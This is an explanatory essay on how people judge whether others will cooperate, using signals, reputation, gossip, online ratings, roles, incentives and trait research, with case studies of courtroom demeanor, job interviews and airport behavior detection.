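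This is the closest of the three cases to a signal of pure intention, but the evidence for it is thin. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read about someone who returned a lost wallet, and thought better of those who did so without hesitating. The experiment shows what observers believe but not whether they are right. There is some evidence that people who cooperate decide faster than people who defect, but the model includes the stronger claim that people who don't stop to consider what they would give up will stay loyal when the temptation is large.

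The model also assumes that Ben can't look without Anna noticing. Hoffman and colleagues argue that this is often realistic, because people who are weighing costs take longer to answer or ask revealing questions. But Ben could find out how long the paper is before Anna asks him to read it, and then agree at once.

The signal also depends on Ben expecting to deal with Anna again. In a single round he would earn $10 by helping and an average of $48 by letting her down, so if he is about to leave the office, a quick yes means much less. Similarly, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, some animals exaggerate their sexual displays when close to death, because they have little future left to protect.

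## Reputation and records of past conduct

Anna could also ask Ben's former colleagues whether he repaid them. Their answers would help her even if she couldn't read his face or voice at all. Ben would also have more reason to repay her if he expected her to talk to the next person he asks for a loan. Keeping her $500 could then make it harder for him to borrow, even if he never deals with her again. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, because other people reward or punish Ben for how he treated Anna.

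Suppose, as before, that a loan is worth $200 to Ben if he repays it. Cheating Anna gains him $500, so it is a mistake only if it loses him more than two and a half later loans. If half the people he later asks for a loan will have heard that he cheated, it is a mistake only if he expects to ask more than five people.

### How many people need to know

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out how widely a reputation must spread to keep people cooperating. In their model, players meet at random and almost never meet the same partner twice. In each pair, one player can pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. A player has a good reputation if she helped the last time she could, and a bad one if she refused. Some players, called discriminators, help anyone who doesn't have a bad reputation.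 Defectors never help. Each discriminator knows the reputation of only a share *q* of the others, and gives the rest the benefit of the doubt. Discriminators can keep defectors out only if

*q* > *c*/*b*

A player who refuses to help saves *c*, but has a bad reputation until her next chance to help. If the game goes on long enough, she will on average need help once before then. With probability *q*, her partner knows that she refused and turns her down, so she loses *b*. On average, refusing therefore saves her *c* and loses her *qb*.

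Suppose that covering a colleague's shift costs Ben $20 worth of effort and is worth $100 to the colleague. More than 20% of the people he later depends on must know whether he helped. In the dollar game, where cooperating costs $1 and gives the other player $2, more than half must know. If people interact only a few times, a bad reputation has less time to hurt them, so the average number of rounds must also exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). For the $20 favor, this gives:

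| Share who know a player's reputation | Average number of rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 1.5 |
| 50% | more than 2.3 |
| 25% | more than 9 |
| 20% or less | no number is enough |

Reputation works better in small groups. In one of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, about ten people saw each act, however large the group. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, even though helpers gave up only a tenth of what recipients gained.

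The simulations also show how reputation can break down. Once defectors are gone, people who help everyone do as well as discriminators, and their numbers can grow by chance. Defectors then return, because fewer people punish them, and the cycle starts again. Punishers in this model also damage their own reputations. If Anna refuses to help a known cheat, her reputation gets worse, because it reflects only whether she helped, not why she refused.

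### Past moves compared with faces

*Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* allows a direct comparison of appearance and one past move as clues to whether a person will cooperate. Pairs of students played a split-or-steal game for $10. Then 422 people from around the world guessed what each student had done. Some saw only an identification number. Others also saw a gender label, a photograph or a silent clip of two to three seconds, taken just before the student chose.

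Seeing a student's face helped raters predict the student's first choice only by revealing gender. In the first round, 86% of the women and 61% of the men chose to split, and raters who saw a photograph or clip did no better than those who saw only a gender label. Overall, raters expected cooperation from 60% of the students who cooperated and 55% of those who didn't, an odds ratio of about 1.2. People predict cooperation better after a conversation about the game. Looking for longer doesn't seem to help, since *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced* found that raters became less accurate when they had more time to deliberate.

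Before guessing what each student would do in the second round, the raters learned what the student and the student's partner had done in the first. Every group became more accurate, including the one that saw only numbers. The measure of accuracy doesn't depend on how common cooperation is, so the improvement can't come from a change in the base rate. Seeing faces now helped too, mainly when at least one player had tried to take everything, though it isn't clear why.

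The design has two weaknesses. Nobody guessed the second round without seeing the first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The students also kept the same partner, so the first round showed how the two had treated each other as well as something of their character. If Ben has just taken $10 from someone who offered to split it, his partner's next move is easy to guess without knowing anything else about either of them.

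A Dutch experiment tested how seeing a partner's face and hearing what the partner did affect cooperation rather than accuracy. Fifty-eight pairs of students played 90 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without talking, and a screen hid their faces from each other in half the rounds. After each round, some pairs heard what the partner had done, some heard nothing, and some heard reports that were wrong half the time.

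Seeing the partner's face multiplied the odds of cooperating by 1.19, and accurate reports multiplied them by 5.16 compared with no reports. A pair that would otherwise cooperate half the time would cooperate 54% of the time with faces and 84% with accurate reports. The estimate for reports is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 21, so the true gap between the two effects could be much smaller. Pairs who heard unreliable reports cooperated least, but their difference from pairs who heard no reports could be due to chance.

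When players heard that their partner had defected, seeing the partner multiplied their odds of cooperating by 1.54. When they heard that the partner had cooperated, seeing the partner made no difference. Face-to-face contact seems to have made people more forgiving, which is different from helping them judge whom to trust.

*Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski, 2008) describes an experiment in which 132 students could each pay €1.25 to give another student €2 in the first six rounds. At the end, they decided how much money to return as receivers in a trust game, knowing that nobody would learn their choices. Students who had helped more often returned more. The published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.28, twice the 0.14 that Foo and colleagues found for faces, even though the figure for faces comes mostly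 from averaging many judges.

If Anna sorted her 200 borrowers by a record this informative, 64 of the top 100 would repay, compared with 36 of the bottom 100. Sorting them by a panel's average ratings of their faces would give 57 and 43, and sorting them by her own impressions only about 53 and 47. But the students made all these choices in a single session, so a record from another year or another kind of situation would probably be less predictive.

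### How gossip carries a record

Anna will rarely see a complete record of what Ben has done, but she may hear about him from other people. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* defines gossip as one person telling another about someone who is absent or unaware of what is being said. Gossip can spread reputations to people who didn't see the conduct themselves, but it can also distort those reputations.

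Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007), in *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, tested this with 14 groups of nine students, who wrote short comments about how other players had behaved. The comments were mostly truthful, and readers helped players with good comments more often than players with bad ones. But students who read comments helped generous players less often, and selfish players more often, than students who saw what those players had done. The readers may have been cautious because they knew that a writer might have seen only some of a player's choices.

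Sommerfeld (2008), in *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View*, reports that gossip invented by the experimenter changed students' decisions even when they could see the player's real record. For example, Anna may lend Ben less after a colleague calls him unreliable, even though she knows he has always repaid on time.

More comments can reduce this problem. In the 2008 experiment, the writers saw all six of a player's decisions and wrote comments of up to 50 characters. Other students then saw the full record, one comment or three comments by different writers, and decided whether to help that player. The table shows how often they helped, as estimated from lines fitted to the results.

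| What the student saw | Player had helped once in six rounds | Player had helped every time |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 37% | 80% |
| One comment | 26% | 75% |
| Three comments | 16% | 84% |

Three comments separated generous from selfish players better than the record did, perhaps because readers could follow other people's judgments instead of making their own. Each line is based on only six group averages, so the exact figures are uncertain. One misleading comment did little harm when others contradicted it. Students helped 32% of the time after two negative comments and a positive one, and 71% of the time after two positive comments and a negative one.

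The writers in these experiments gained nothing by lying, but Ben's friends might want to protect him, and a rival for his job might want to harm him. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* argues that the benefit depends on why people gossip. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes gossip as an easy but risky way to punish cheats, because the cheat may find out who has been talking. Some of Ben's former colleagues might therefore say nothing about a debt he never paid.

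### The Maghribi traders

Merchants faced Anna's problem on a larger scale when they sent goods abroad. In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish traders around the Mediterranean, now called the Maghribi traders, relied on overseas agents to sell their goods. An agent in Sicily could sell a merchant's cloth, report a lower price than he got and keep the difference.

The economist Avner Greif studied medieval traders' business letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) and later work, he argued that the traders hired one another as agents, shared news of cheating in their letters, and collectively refused to hire anyone who had cheated one of them.

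Greif also explained why a merchant would join a boycott over money that someone else had lost. An agent has a lot to lose by cheating if every other merchant would then stop hiring him. An agent whom nobody else will hire has much less to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Each merchant therefore has a selfish reason to avoid him. This removes a problem in Nowak and Sigmund's model, where punishing someone hurts the punisher.

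Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute this account in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2012). They reexamined Greif's examples and found that none showed a coalition operating. They argue that the traders used courts to enforce agreements, and that those who relied on reputation did so without a group-wide boycott. Greif has defended his reading. Both sides accept that a trader's reputation mattered, but the case is weak evidence that reputation can replace the law.

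### What a good record is worth online

Online marketplaces publish records of strangers' conduct, which serve buyers much as credit scores serve lenders. In *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Paul Resnick and colleagues measured what such a record is worth. An established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and others under new names created for the experiment. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when he used his usual name. The seller was the same and the goods were similar, so the difference came from the record attached to the name.

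That premium gives sellers a reason to stay honest. A dealer who sells $5,000 worth of goods a month earns about $400 a month more under a trusted name. If he stole a $300 payment and lost that name, he would be worse off within a month. But bad reviews may not always hurt a seller this much. In a smaller test by the same team, one or two complaints against a new seller made no difference to what buyers would pay.

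### How ratings fail

Ratings become less informative when people are reluctant to give bad ones. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden found that average ratings in an online marketplace for freelance work rose steadily over several years. They attribute much of the rise to employers who didn't want to harm the people they had hired. As high ratings become normal, a four-star rating does more damage, so employers feel more pressure to give five.

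Suppose 70% of good freelancers and 30% of bad ones get five stars for a job. If half of all freelancers are good, a five-star rating raises the chance that someone is good from 50% to 70%. If ratings then inflate until 95% of good freelancers and 90% of bad ones get five stars, the same rating raises the chance to only 51%.

Sellers can also buy praise. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through Facebook groups, typically refunding them for the product in return for five stars. The products' ratings and sales rose at first. When sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that many real customers were disappointed. In the gossip experiments, three comments work better than one because the writers are independent. Fifty reviews bought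 by one seller don't offer that protection because they aren't independent.

A seller with a bad record may be able to start again under a new name, as the postcard dealer did with permission. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) analyzes this problem. If anyone can take a new identity at will, nobody needs to keep a record worse than a blank one. People must then treat newcomers with some suspicion, or cheaters would face no penalty. Honest newcomers therefore get worse terms until they have proved themselves. Ben, who joined the office only last month, is in much the same position.

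People can also build a good record in order to cheat later. Someone could sell 50 cheap phone cases honestly, then take payment for ten laptops and disappear. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found signs of a related pattern on eBay, where sellers received more negative feedback just before they left than their earlier average. Some of them may have been failing rather than cheating, since a struggling business also sends goods late. But a record is least reliable when its owner will soon stop needing it, or when the temptation is much bigger than any in the record. If Ben has repaid $10 for lunch many times, Anna has learned little about whether he would repay $500.

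Language models make it easier to fill a record with fake customer reviews. In *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"* (2025), Weiyao Meng, John Harvey and colleagues asked people to tell real product reviews from ones written by a model. People were right 50.8% of the time, no better than guessing, and language models did as badly or worse. Stronger models might be better at detecting fake reviews, but they would probably also write more convincing ones.

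The researchers recommend that platforms verify that reviewers bought the product. That would stop a seller from inventing customers, but not from refunding real ones in exchange for praise.

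## Predicting people from roles, norms and incentives

Anna deals with many people without knowing how they have behaved before or what they feel. When she buys a sandwich, she expects the cashier to scan it, charge the price on the label and give her the right change. He expects her to pay. Both are almost always right, although neither knows whether the other is kind, honest or worried about the rent.

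### Roles in place of minds

Philosophers use the word mindreading for working out what other people think, want or feel. Lavelle, in *Mindreading and Social Cognition*, distinguishes it from broader social abilities, because people can deal successfully with someone without attributing any mental state to them. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that routine dealings usually work this way. A diner who recognizes someone as the waiter already knows roughly what he will do. Heidi Maibom argues similarly that people can rely on their knowledge of social structures, such as the relation between a teacher and a student.

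In *The Folk Psychological Spiral*, Andrews (2015) lists ten ways of understanding people, including norms, stereotypes, past behavior and mindreading. In her grocery store example, shoppers may take a cart, a basket or neither, but shouldn't sing an aria or knock over the canned tomatoes. These norms narrow down what a shopper will do, but not which food she will buy. To predict that, an observer needs to know something about her, such as what she plans to cook.

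People form expectations from roles quickly. In *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger measured how fast people read short passages and found that roles such as cashier or doctor shaped what readers expected a character to do and know. Silicon Canals' *I need this truck moved, you’re making me late for work* reports on a 2026 paper by the same team, in which readers took about 213 milliseconds longer over the last few words, averaged over three stories, when the character was a customer rather than someone whose job fitted the events, such as a postal worker.

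In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that people have an intuitive theory of roles and rules that is as powerful as their theory of minds. The reading experiments support the claim that people use roles to predict behavior, but they can't show how often those predictions are right, because the researchers wrote the stories.

### How norms make people predictable

Roles are useful for prediction only if most people stick to them. McGeer (2015) argues in *Mind-making practices* that people learn to follow roles much as they learn chess. A player who has mastered the rules and strategies can often see what an opponent is planning, because the opponent has learned the same ones. If the opponent moves a rook diagonally, she tells him that he can't do that instead of looking for a theory that explains the move.

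On McGeer's "regulative view", people treat each other's thoughts and actions in the same way. If Ben says he has no money and then buys drinks for the whole office, Anna will probably demand an explanation before she revises her theory of his mind. His explanation creates new expectations. Andrews points out that someone who blames traffic when he is late can use that excuse only occasionally, because colleagues will then expect him to allow for traffic.

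Tadeusz Zawidzki calls this process mindshaping. His *What Is Mindshaping?* (2026) starts from the problem that any behavior is compatible with endless combinations of beliefs and desires. Ben might avoid Anna because he can't repay her, because he is planning her birthday party or because he has a cold. People can still read one another partly because imitation, teaching, norms and the stories they tell about themselves make them more alike, so an observer can ignore most of the possibilities.

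This theory predicts that people will understand each other less well when they follow different norms. McGeer's examples are people from unfamiliar cultures, and autistic and non-autistic people, who she says have equal trouble understanding each other. The in-group advantage in judging posed faces also fits the theory. But it doesn't show that people rely more on norms than on mindreading, since practice could also make them better at reading the minds of their own group.

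A common objection is that people can't shape each other's minds without first reading them. A teacher who wants to correct a child's mistaken belief has to notice that the child holds it. Zawidzki accepts that this is the main challenge to his view. *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading* (Peters, 2018) argues that each process depends on the other and neither comes first. Peters also discusses self-fulfilling expectations. In one example, a cabinetmaker wrongly believes that his son wants to follow him into the trade, and gives him tools and praise until he does. Such effects are real, but a large review that Peters cites found that they were often moderate and short-lived.

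In a review of Zawidzki's *Mindshaping*, Huebner (2013) thinks the central idea is probably true but would like a clearer account of the mechanisms behind it. Peters's middle position seems the most plausible, and the rival views disagree more about which ability came first than about daily life. Andrews accepts that people sometimes need mindreading to predict behavior, but only in fairly strange situations. Anna's situation is ordinary but hard. Everyone in the office agrees that Ben should repay her, but she can't tell from this norm whether he is one of the people who will break it for $500.

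### What payoffs predict

Incentives can help predict what people do where norms leave room for temptation. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had 348 people play the game once. A player who defected against a cooperator got $7 and the cooperator got $1, while two defectors got $2 each. Two cooperators got $3, $4, $5 or $6 each, and only this amount changed between sessions.

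After choosing, the players guessed what percentage of people in their session had cooperated, and earned $3 if they were within five points. Another 199 people read the instructions and guessed without playing.

| Payoff to each of two cooperators | Cooperated | Players' average guess | Non-players' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23% | 32% | 46% |
| $4 | 34% | 43% | 53% |
| $5 | 51% | 48% | 56% |
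| $6 | 60% | 58% | 63% |

If everyone had cared only about their own winnings, nobody would have cooperated at any of these payoffs. Incentives changed how many people cooperated, and the players' guesses followed the change well. The non-players expected too much cooperation, especially when cooperating paid least. Players' guesses also depended on their own choices. At the $5 payoff, cooperators guessed a cooperation rate of 65%, and defectors guessed 30%.

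These guesses about groups can also be used to predict individuals. A judge who always predicted defection would have been right about 58% of the 348 players. A judge who followed the players' average guesses, and so predicted cooperation only at the $6 payoff, would have been right about 63%. The second judge's odds ratio would be about 2.7, compared with 2.19 for people who had talked to their partners beforehand. So a judge who knew only the payoffs could do about as well as someone who had spent up to half an hour with the player.

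The comparison makes payoffs look more predictive than they otherwise would, because Charness and colleagues deliberately varied them. Predictions based on payoffs are the same for everyone who faces the same payoffs. They could help Anna decide whether to lend $50 or $500, but not whether to lend to Ben or to the colleague at the next desk.

### Acting out a conflict

Incentives are harder to assess in real disputes, where people bargain, lose their tempers and care about more than money. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested three ways of predicting how six real disputes had ended. In one dispute, nurses went on strike because management had offered them a much smaller raise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Participants read a description of the dispute and chose from a list of possible outcomes.

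Some participants, mostly students, used only their judgment. Game theorists, with a median of about six years' experience, used whatever method they liked. In the third method, each student took a role, such as union negotiator or manager, and the group acted out the dispute until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Their decision counted as the forecast. The table shows how often each method's forecasts matched the real outcome.

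| Dispute | Guessing at random | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demanding government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Proposed deal between a manufacturer and a retailer | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| Football players' share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company and a harmful drug | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
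| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **28%** | **37%** | **64%** |

The game theorists did better than unaided judgment only because of the drug company case. Without it, they averaged 28% accuracy, the same as guessing at random. The drug company's directors made their decision with no customers or regulators in the room, and acted much as a theory of self-interest would predict. In the other disputes, people had to deal with each other face to face.

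*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) added three disputes to an earlier five. The new ones were of kinds that game theorists had said were better suited to game theory. Across all eight disputes, game theorists predicted correctly 31% of the time, students using their own judgment 32%, and role-players 62%.

People predict the decisions made in a dispute better by acting out the roles than by imagining them. In *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011), people thought through how each side would see nine disputes, then predicted the decisions. Students were right 33% of the time and postgraduates at a naval school, whom the researchers counted as experts, 31%, against 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the same disputes reached 60%. Similarly, imagining a partner's day doesn't help people predict the partner's opinions.

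The students knew nothing about the personalities of the real negotiators, so their success suggests that roles and the way people respond to each other determine much of what happens in a dispute. But the evidence consists of hundreds of forecasts about only a handful of disputes, so it can't show how well the method works on others. Much of it also comes from the same few researchers. Every method did poorly on the artists' dispute, including role-play, which was right less than a third of the time.

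### Traits and single acts

People often explain behavior by character even when the situation explains it better. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel found that measures of personality rarely correlated above 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation. He drew on work from the 1920s by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Honesty on one test correlated with honesty on another at only 0.23 on average. If Anna sorted her 200 borrowers by a test that correlated 0.23 with repayment, about 62 of the top hundred would repay, compared with 38 of the bottom hundred.

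Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett argue in *The Person and the Situation* (1991) that people expect far more consistency than this and overlook how much circumstances affect behavior. For example, in a well-known 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who were running late.

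Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure, much as one exam question is a poor measure of a student. Averaging many acts reveals the stable part of a person's behavior. If Hartshorne and May's tests all correlated at 0.23, a child's average on nine of them would correlate with the average on nine others at about 0.73. This supports the idea that some people are more honest than others, but it helps less with Anna's question, which is about one loan. The nine-test average would correlate with a single further test at only about 0.41, and averaging any number of tests would not raise that above 0.48.

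David Funder and Daniel Ozer replied differently in 1983. They converted the results of famous experiments on the power of situations, including Darley and Batson's, into correlations of between 0.36 and 0.42. By this measure, situations predict single acts only slightly better than traits do. The two sides had disagreed partly because the effects of traits were reported as correlations and the effects of situations as vivid percentages.

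Anna can therefore learn something useful from Ben's character if she has seen a lot of his behavior. If she has only known him for a month, the size of the loan and what he stands to lose are probably better guides.

### Trust and assurance

The psychologists Toshio and Midori Yamagishi (1994) distinguish trust, which is expecting someone to behave well because of their goodwill, from assurance, which is expecting it because of their incentives. If Ben's employer deducts the $500 from his pay and sends it to Anna, she has assurance. If he could easily keep the money and she expects him to repay it because he is decent, she trusts him.

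The Yamagishis found that Americans reported more trust in people in general than Japanese respondents did, which surprised people who thought of Japan as a high-trust society. They proposed that lasting relationships in Japan provided assurance, so people had less need to judge strangers. Toshio Yamagishi later argued that people who depend on assurance also get less practice at judging character. In the 1997 Japanese experiment, only high trusters predicted their partners accurately. That result fits his argument, but it is weak evidence for a claim about whole societies.

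In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin describes trust as "encapsulated interest", which makes incentives part of trust. Anna trusts Ben to repay her if she thinks he has his own reasons to take her interests seriously, typically because he wants their relationship to continue. It isn't enough for their interests to coincide, as they do when two drivers both want to avoid a crash. The Yamagishis would count much of what Hardin calls trust as assurance, since it depends on what Ben stands to lose.

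Hardin's account explains why people trust colleagues more than strangers without assuming that they can read their colleagues' character. It has trouble explaining why people behave well when they have nothing to gain. In Jaeger and colleagues' trust game, most receivers returned some money to senders they would never deal with again. A judge who looked only at incentives would have expected all the receivers to keep everything, and couldn't have picked out the minority who did.

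### When roles and incentives mislead

Roles are least helpful for predicting people in new situations, where people haven't yet settled what anyone should do. A role can also make conflicting demands. In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues, a stranger claiming to be a doctor phoned 22 hospital nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Nurses were supposed to follow doctors' orders, but hospital rules forbade taking this kind of order by phone. Twenty-one of the nurses went to give the drug before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would refuse.

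A 1977 study by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got almost the opposite result. The nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues, and only two of 18 complied. Knowing the nurses' role wasn't enough to predict either outcome, because observers also needed to know what the nurses understood about the drug and whom they could ask.

Hofling's caller also shows how an impostor can exploit a role by claiming it. The more people rely on a uniform or a job title, the more a robber or fraudster gains by using one. People notice when someone breaks a role, since Baker and colleagues' readers found such events more surprising. But the readers were also more likely to misremember those events, so a witness to odd behavior may later give an unreliable account of it.

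Hidden incentives can make a prediction wrong even when the reasoning is sound. Anna may judge correctly that Ben would never cheat someone he has to see every morning, but not know that he has accepted a job in another city and leaves the day after payday.

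## Institutions that rely on reading people

Courts, employers and airports judge far more strangers than Anna does, and many of them trust their staff to do it by watching and listening. If people are as hard to read as the experiments suggest, these institutions should make a lot of mistakes, unless their judgments depend mostly on something other than reading people.

### Witnesses in court

English and American courts have long assumed that a witness's manner, which lawyers call demeanor, helps show whether the witness is telling the truth. According to *Demeanor* (Wellborn, 1991), this belief is part of the reason that witnesses normally have to testify in person, that people accused of crimes have a right to confront the witnesses against them, and that appeal judges are reluctant to overturn the findings of a trial judge who saw the witnesses. In 1919, the British judge Lord Shaw defended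 this reluctance by saying that a transcript can't reproduce the impression left by a witness's hesitations or "even the turns of an eyelid".

Two experiments suggest that watching a witness helps people judge honesty little, if at all, compared with reading the same words. In a 1968 experiment that Wellborn describes, people judged whether a student in an interview had altered an exam paper. Those who read a transcript or heard a recording were right about 77% of the time, and those who watched were right 58% of the time. Those students were only playing a role, but a 1979 study used real lies, told by criminal justice students who thought their school would learn how well they had lied. On factual questions, observers who read transcripts were right 62.5% of the time, those who had video with sound 63.7%, and those who saw only silent pictures 46.7%.

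Spottswood (2011), in *Live Hearings and Paper Trials*, concludes that judges are more likely to be deceived when they watch witnesses live than when they read a transcript. Several studies found no difference, however, so the evidence that watching reduces accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it adds little.

A trial might help people judge witnesses better than these experiments did, because judges and jurors hear other evidence, lawyers cross-examine the witnesses, and jurors discuss what they heard. Wellborn doubts that any of this makes demeanor more useful. Hostile questions make honest people nervous, and observers then take the nervousness for guilt. He may have been too pessimistic about discussion. The Jury Expert describes three experiments from 2015 in which groups who talked before deciding were right 62%, 60% and 53% of the time, compared with 54%, 54% and 49% for individuals.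 Even the best groups were still wrong more than a third of the time.

Witnesses can also be honest but mistaken. In 1979, psychologists staged a theft 127 times, each time in front of one witness, who then tried to pick the thief from photographs. Mock jurors watched cross-examinations of 24 witnesses who had chosen correctly and 18 who had not. They believed the mistaken witnesses as often as the accurate ones, mainly because they trusted confident witnesses.

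Some judges now doubt the old assumption that demeanor shows whether someone is honest. In *Would you believe it?* (2022), a talk to a family law conference, Lord Leggatt, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, said that demeanor is hardly a better guide to honesty than a coin toss. Before he spoke, 85% of an audience of about 200 had said that demeanor might offer important information. He described experiments in which Timothy Levine chose videos of people whose manner either matched or contradicted their actual honesty. Observers were usually 70–80% accurate when honest people looked honest and liars looked dishonest. When people's manner was misleading, accuracy fell to 30–40%. Experienced US government agents did worst with honest-looking liars, whom they believed 85% of the time.

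The assumption burdens witnesses too. In 2012, Canada's Supreme Court held that a judge may order a woman who says she was sexually assaulted to remove her face veil if her testimony is important and the defense disputes her honesty. A later experiment in three countries found that people judged the honesty of veiled speakers at least as accurately as that of unveiled ones, although critics have questioned its methods. *Unmasking Demeanor* (Simon-Kerr, 2020) describes similar legal obstacles to letting American witnesses wear masks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

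Courts have not settled how much weight to give a person's demeanor. In July 2022, two English judges each decided, within days of each other, whether a father had injured his baby. One refused to draw conclusions from the father's demeanor, and the other gave substantial weight to her impression that the father was "wholly believable". In the United States, Georgia's standard jury instructions let jurors consider a defendant's demeanor when deciding whether he meant to commit a crime (quoted in Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr 2025). Judicature's *The Changing Science on Memory and Demeanor* criticizes American judges for doing almost nothing in response to the research, except on eyewitness identification.

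Courts depend on demeanor less than their rules imply, because most cases have better evidence. Leggatt points out that emails and other records are usually more reliable than what a witness remembers years later, and that DNA tests have almost ended courtroom arguments about who fathered a child. Demeanor matters most when one person's word is nearly all the court has, as may happen when a baby has been injured.

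### Job interviews

Employers similarly rely on the impression they form of an applicant in a half-hour conversation. Researchers test these impressions by correlating interview ratings with how well people later do the job. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful. In a structured one, every applicant answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores the answers in a set way.

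Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that most selection methods work less well than psychologists had thought. Employers see the performance only of people they hired, who are more alike than the people who applied, and that makes a selection method look weaker than it is. Earlier researchers corrected for this, but applied large corrections to studies of existing employees, where the problem is usually small. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compares the estimates:

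| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Suppose a firm interviews and rates 200 applicants, and that ratings and job performance follow bell curves. With structured interviews, about 64 of the 100 highest-rated applicants would be better than average at the job. With unstructured interviews, about 56 would be. Results vary a lot between workplaces, and in about one in ten, an unstructured interview would have no value.

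Interviews can even make judgments worse. Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, asked students to predict other students' grades from information such as their past grades. Students made worse predictions when they had also interviewed the person. Some interviewees answered questions at random, and the interviewers formed impressions of them just as confidently.

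Managers' instincts about applicants also do poorly against tests. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires. A structured interview does better, but by making the conversation more like an exam.

### Airport behavior detection

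The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) relied on reading strangers in its program Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), which had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports by 2012. The officers watched people in line, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave points for signs of stress, fear or deception. They searched passengers who got enough points and talked casually with them, and could then call the police. The TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT since 2007, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

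Suppose 100 of 10 million travelers are hiding a plan to do harm, and officers are as accurate as the judges in Bond and DePaulo's data, who recognized 47% of lies and 61% of truths. The officers would flag 47 of the 100, along with about 3.9 million innocent people. Only one flagged traveler in 83,000 would be dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 if the officers chose people at random.

Real officers flagged far fewer people, because a passenger needed a certain number of points to be flagged. But a stricter threshold also misses more of the people it is meant to catch. If suspicion follows a bell curve and officers separate the two groups as poorly as laboratory judges do, a threshold that flagged only one innocent traveler in 10,000 would stop about 1,000 innocent people and have roughly a 2% chance of catching any of the 100.

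Better officers wouldn't solve the problem, because dangerous passengers are so rare. Officers who judged 95% of dangerous passengers and 95% of innocent ones correctly would still stop more than 5,000 innocent people for every dangerous one. Metal detectors also raise many false alarms, but a guard can settle each one by looking in the passenger's pocket, and there is no similar way to check what a passenger is planning.

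SPOT's results are hard to interpret. Over two years at 49 airports, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and passed 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those referred for screening. In the program's first four and a half years, according to Skift, none of the 1,083 arrests was for terrorism. There may have been no terrorists to find, so this doesn't prove that officers missed any. TSA officials also said they rarely heard how other agencies' investigations ended.

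A government study published in 2011 found that SPOT identified more high-risk passengers, such as people with fake documents, than random selection did. GAO rejected this as evidence that the program worked. The officers knew which passengers had been picked at random, and at one airport they called out numbers that came to mind instead of following the random procedure. GAO also cites a small study of a similar program abroad, in which passengers whom officers chose for their behavior faced more follow-up questioning than randomly chosen ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers chosen for their behavior with others who looked similar, which suggests that the officers were responding to appearance.

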